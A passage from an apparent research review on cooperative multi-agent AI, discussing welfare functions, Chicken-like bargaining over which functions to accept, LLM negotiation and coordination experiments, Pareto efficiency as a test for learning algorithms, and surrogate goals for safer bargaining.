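The score fell to 0.12 in one of the two mismatched pairings but was 0.92 in the other, probably because the agents' positions differ. If the agent that earns less from the cooperation coin maximises only the total, and its partner's welfare function favours equality, neither agent seeks more than its partner's welfare function would give it. The conflict arises when each agent's welfare function favours that agent. Flexibility in either agent removed most of the loss in the low-scoring pairing.

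But flexibility has a cost. In a protocol from the draft, agents in the concert game announce which welfare functions they accept, and the protocol picks one at random from those on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, each agent uses its default policy. The relevant payoffs are:

| | Second agent accepts only inequity-averse | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts only total reward** | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
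| **First agent accepts both** | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

This is a game of Chicken. Each agent does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists, so the agents now have to bargain over which welfare functions to accept. If they had no preference between the concerts, accepting both would never make them worse off.

Stastny and colleagues write that replacing an agent that accepts one welfare function with one that accepts several is at least a weak Pareto improvement. In the table, this is true if the partner accepts only one function. If the partner accepts several, however, the first agent loses 1 by doing the same.

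### Language models as negotiating partners

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested part of this problem with language models in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*. They told one agent to follow an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice, while negotiating over scarce hospital resources, and designed the task so that no allocation would be best under every framework. But the other agent had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups, so the experiment did not set two welfare functions against each other. Agents with a framework did not consistently maximize what it recommends, so telling a language model to follow a welfare function may not be enough to make it do so.

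Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on symmetric games like the concert example. Copies of the same model chose the same option in only 47% of these scenarios. This low rate is not very surprising, because if each copy independently picks its own favourite with probability *p*, the two match with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 50%. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 matched in 68% of scenarios, perhaps because details in some of them made one option stand out.

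Pairing different models raised the success rate in these scenarios by 6 points, although it lowered the average over all games. The same simple model explains the gain. If two models insist with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of a match is (*p* − *q*)² higher for mixed pairs than the average for same-model pairs. If those probabilities are 90% and 30%, mixed pairs match 66% of the time and same-model pairs average 30%. The model that insists more usually gets its favourite, so better coordination may disadvantage the model that insists less.

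A mediator raised the share of outcomes with the highest total reward by 31 percentage points across the benchmark. But the mediator recommended the actions that maximize Nash welfare, so the researchers had already chosen a welfare function for both sides.

Agents' behavior in symmetric games may also be a poor guide to their behavior in asymmetric ones. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents acted alike when they valued the outcome slightly differently, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the difference was large. When agents negotiated in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), they asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The paper suggests that the agents split resources equally to avoid finding out what each side needed.

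An agent trained on total reward is also vulnerable to a selfish partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to divide coins that are often worth more to one agent than to the other. On average, each agent has the higher valuation equally often, so maximizing the total also gives them equal returns. Agents trained on the total earned 49.9 each per round when paired together. Against selfish agents they earned 17.5 and their partners 50.6, whereas two selfish agents earned 27.5 each. Agents trained with a successor to LOLA retaliated against selfish partners. This protected them from exploitation but reduced their gains from cooperation, as they earned 26.2 against selfish agents and 41.6 with each other.

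### Any efficient outcome or the best equilibrium?

The thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) argues that when agents' interests partly conflict, a key test of learning algorithms should be whether they converge to a Pareto-efficient outcome. The more common test, convergence to a Nash equilibrium, is too weak because mutual defection can be a Nash equilibrium. Baumann considers Pareto efficiency weak enough to be a realistic requirement in many settings. Designers with different welfare functions can also agree on it as a test, since payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) both pass.

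But Pareto efficiency does not help the agents choose between efficient outcomes, and it can allow very bad ones. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient equilibria, (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function does not depend on which agent gets which reward, so it ranks (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10). One could therefore strengthen the test by also rejecting any outcome that no impartial welfare function would select. This would exclude (1, 11) without requiring designers to choose between total reward and equality.

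Baumann suggests starting with partners that use the same or a similar algorithm, because no learner can reach a cooperative outcome with a partner that always defects. The LOLA results show that this test is too lenient if the partners also train together, so a test of Pareto efficiency should include partners from separate training runs.

Baumann discusses a stricter goal, reaching the equilibrium with the highest welfare. This gives agents a definite target, which makes coordination easier if they share it. Baumann says that such an equilibrium is always Pareto-efficient, but this holds only compared with other equilibria. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

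Newer algorithms pursue this goal by fixing the welfare function in advance. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), agents look for the best equilibrium using only their own actions and rewards and one-bit signals, but each must already know how its utility counts towards welfare. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximizes total reward while limiting each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by acting differently. The paper argues that these limits also discourage outcomes in which one agent gives way to another, but they do not in the asymmetric concert game. At (4, 1), the second agent has no regret, because switching to Stravinsky alone would give it 0, so the method would still favour (4, 1) over (2, 2).

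Designers who cannot agree on a welfare function might agree on a bargaining procedure. Garrido-Merchán describes one in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection makes the pie worth less to both. As the agents become more patient, the division approaches the one that maximizes Nash welfare. But a designer who expects to do better under another welfare function has a reason to refuse the procedure.

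Because agreement may fail, Baumann also wants agents to cooperate partially where they can and to keep punishments proportionate. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) test a way to make failure less harmful. They try to get an agent to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to hurt the person it represents. An opponent can then threaten to burn money instead, and if bargaining fails, the person is not hurt. Methods that added steps around the language model worked best, and simple prompting did worse.
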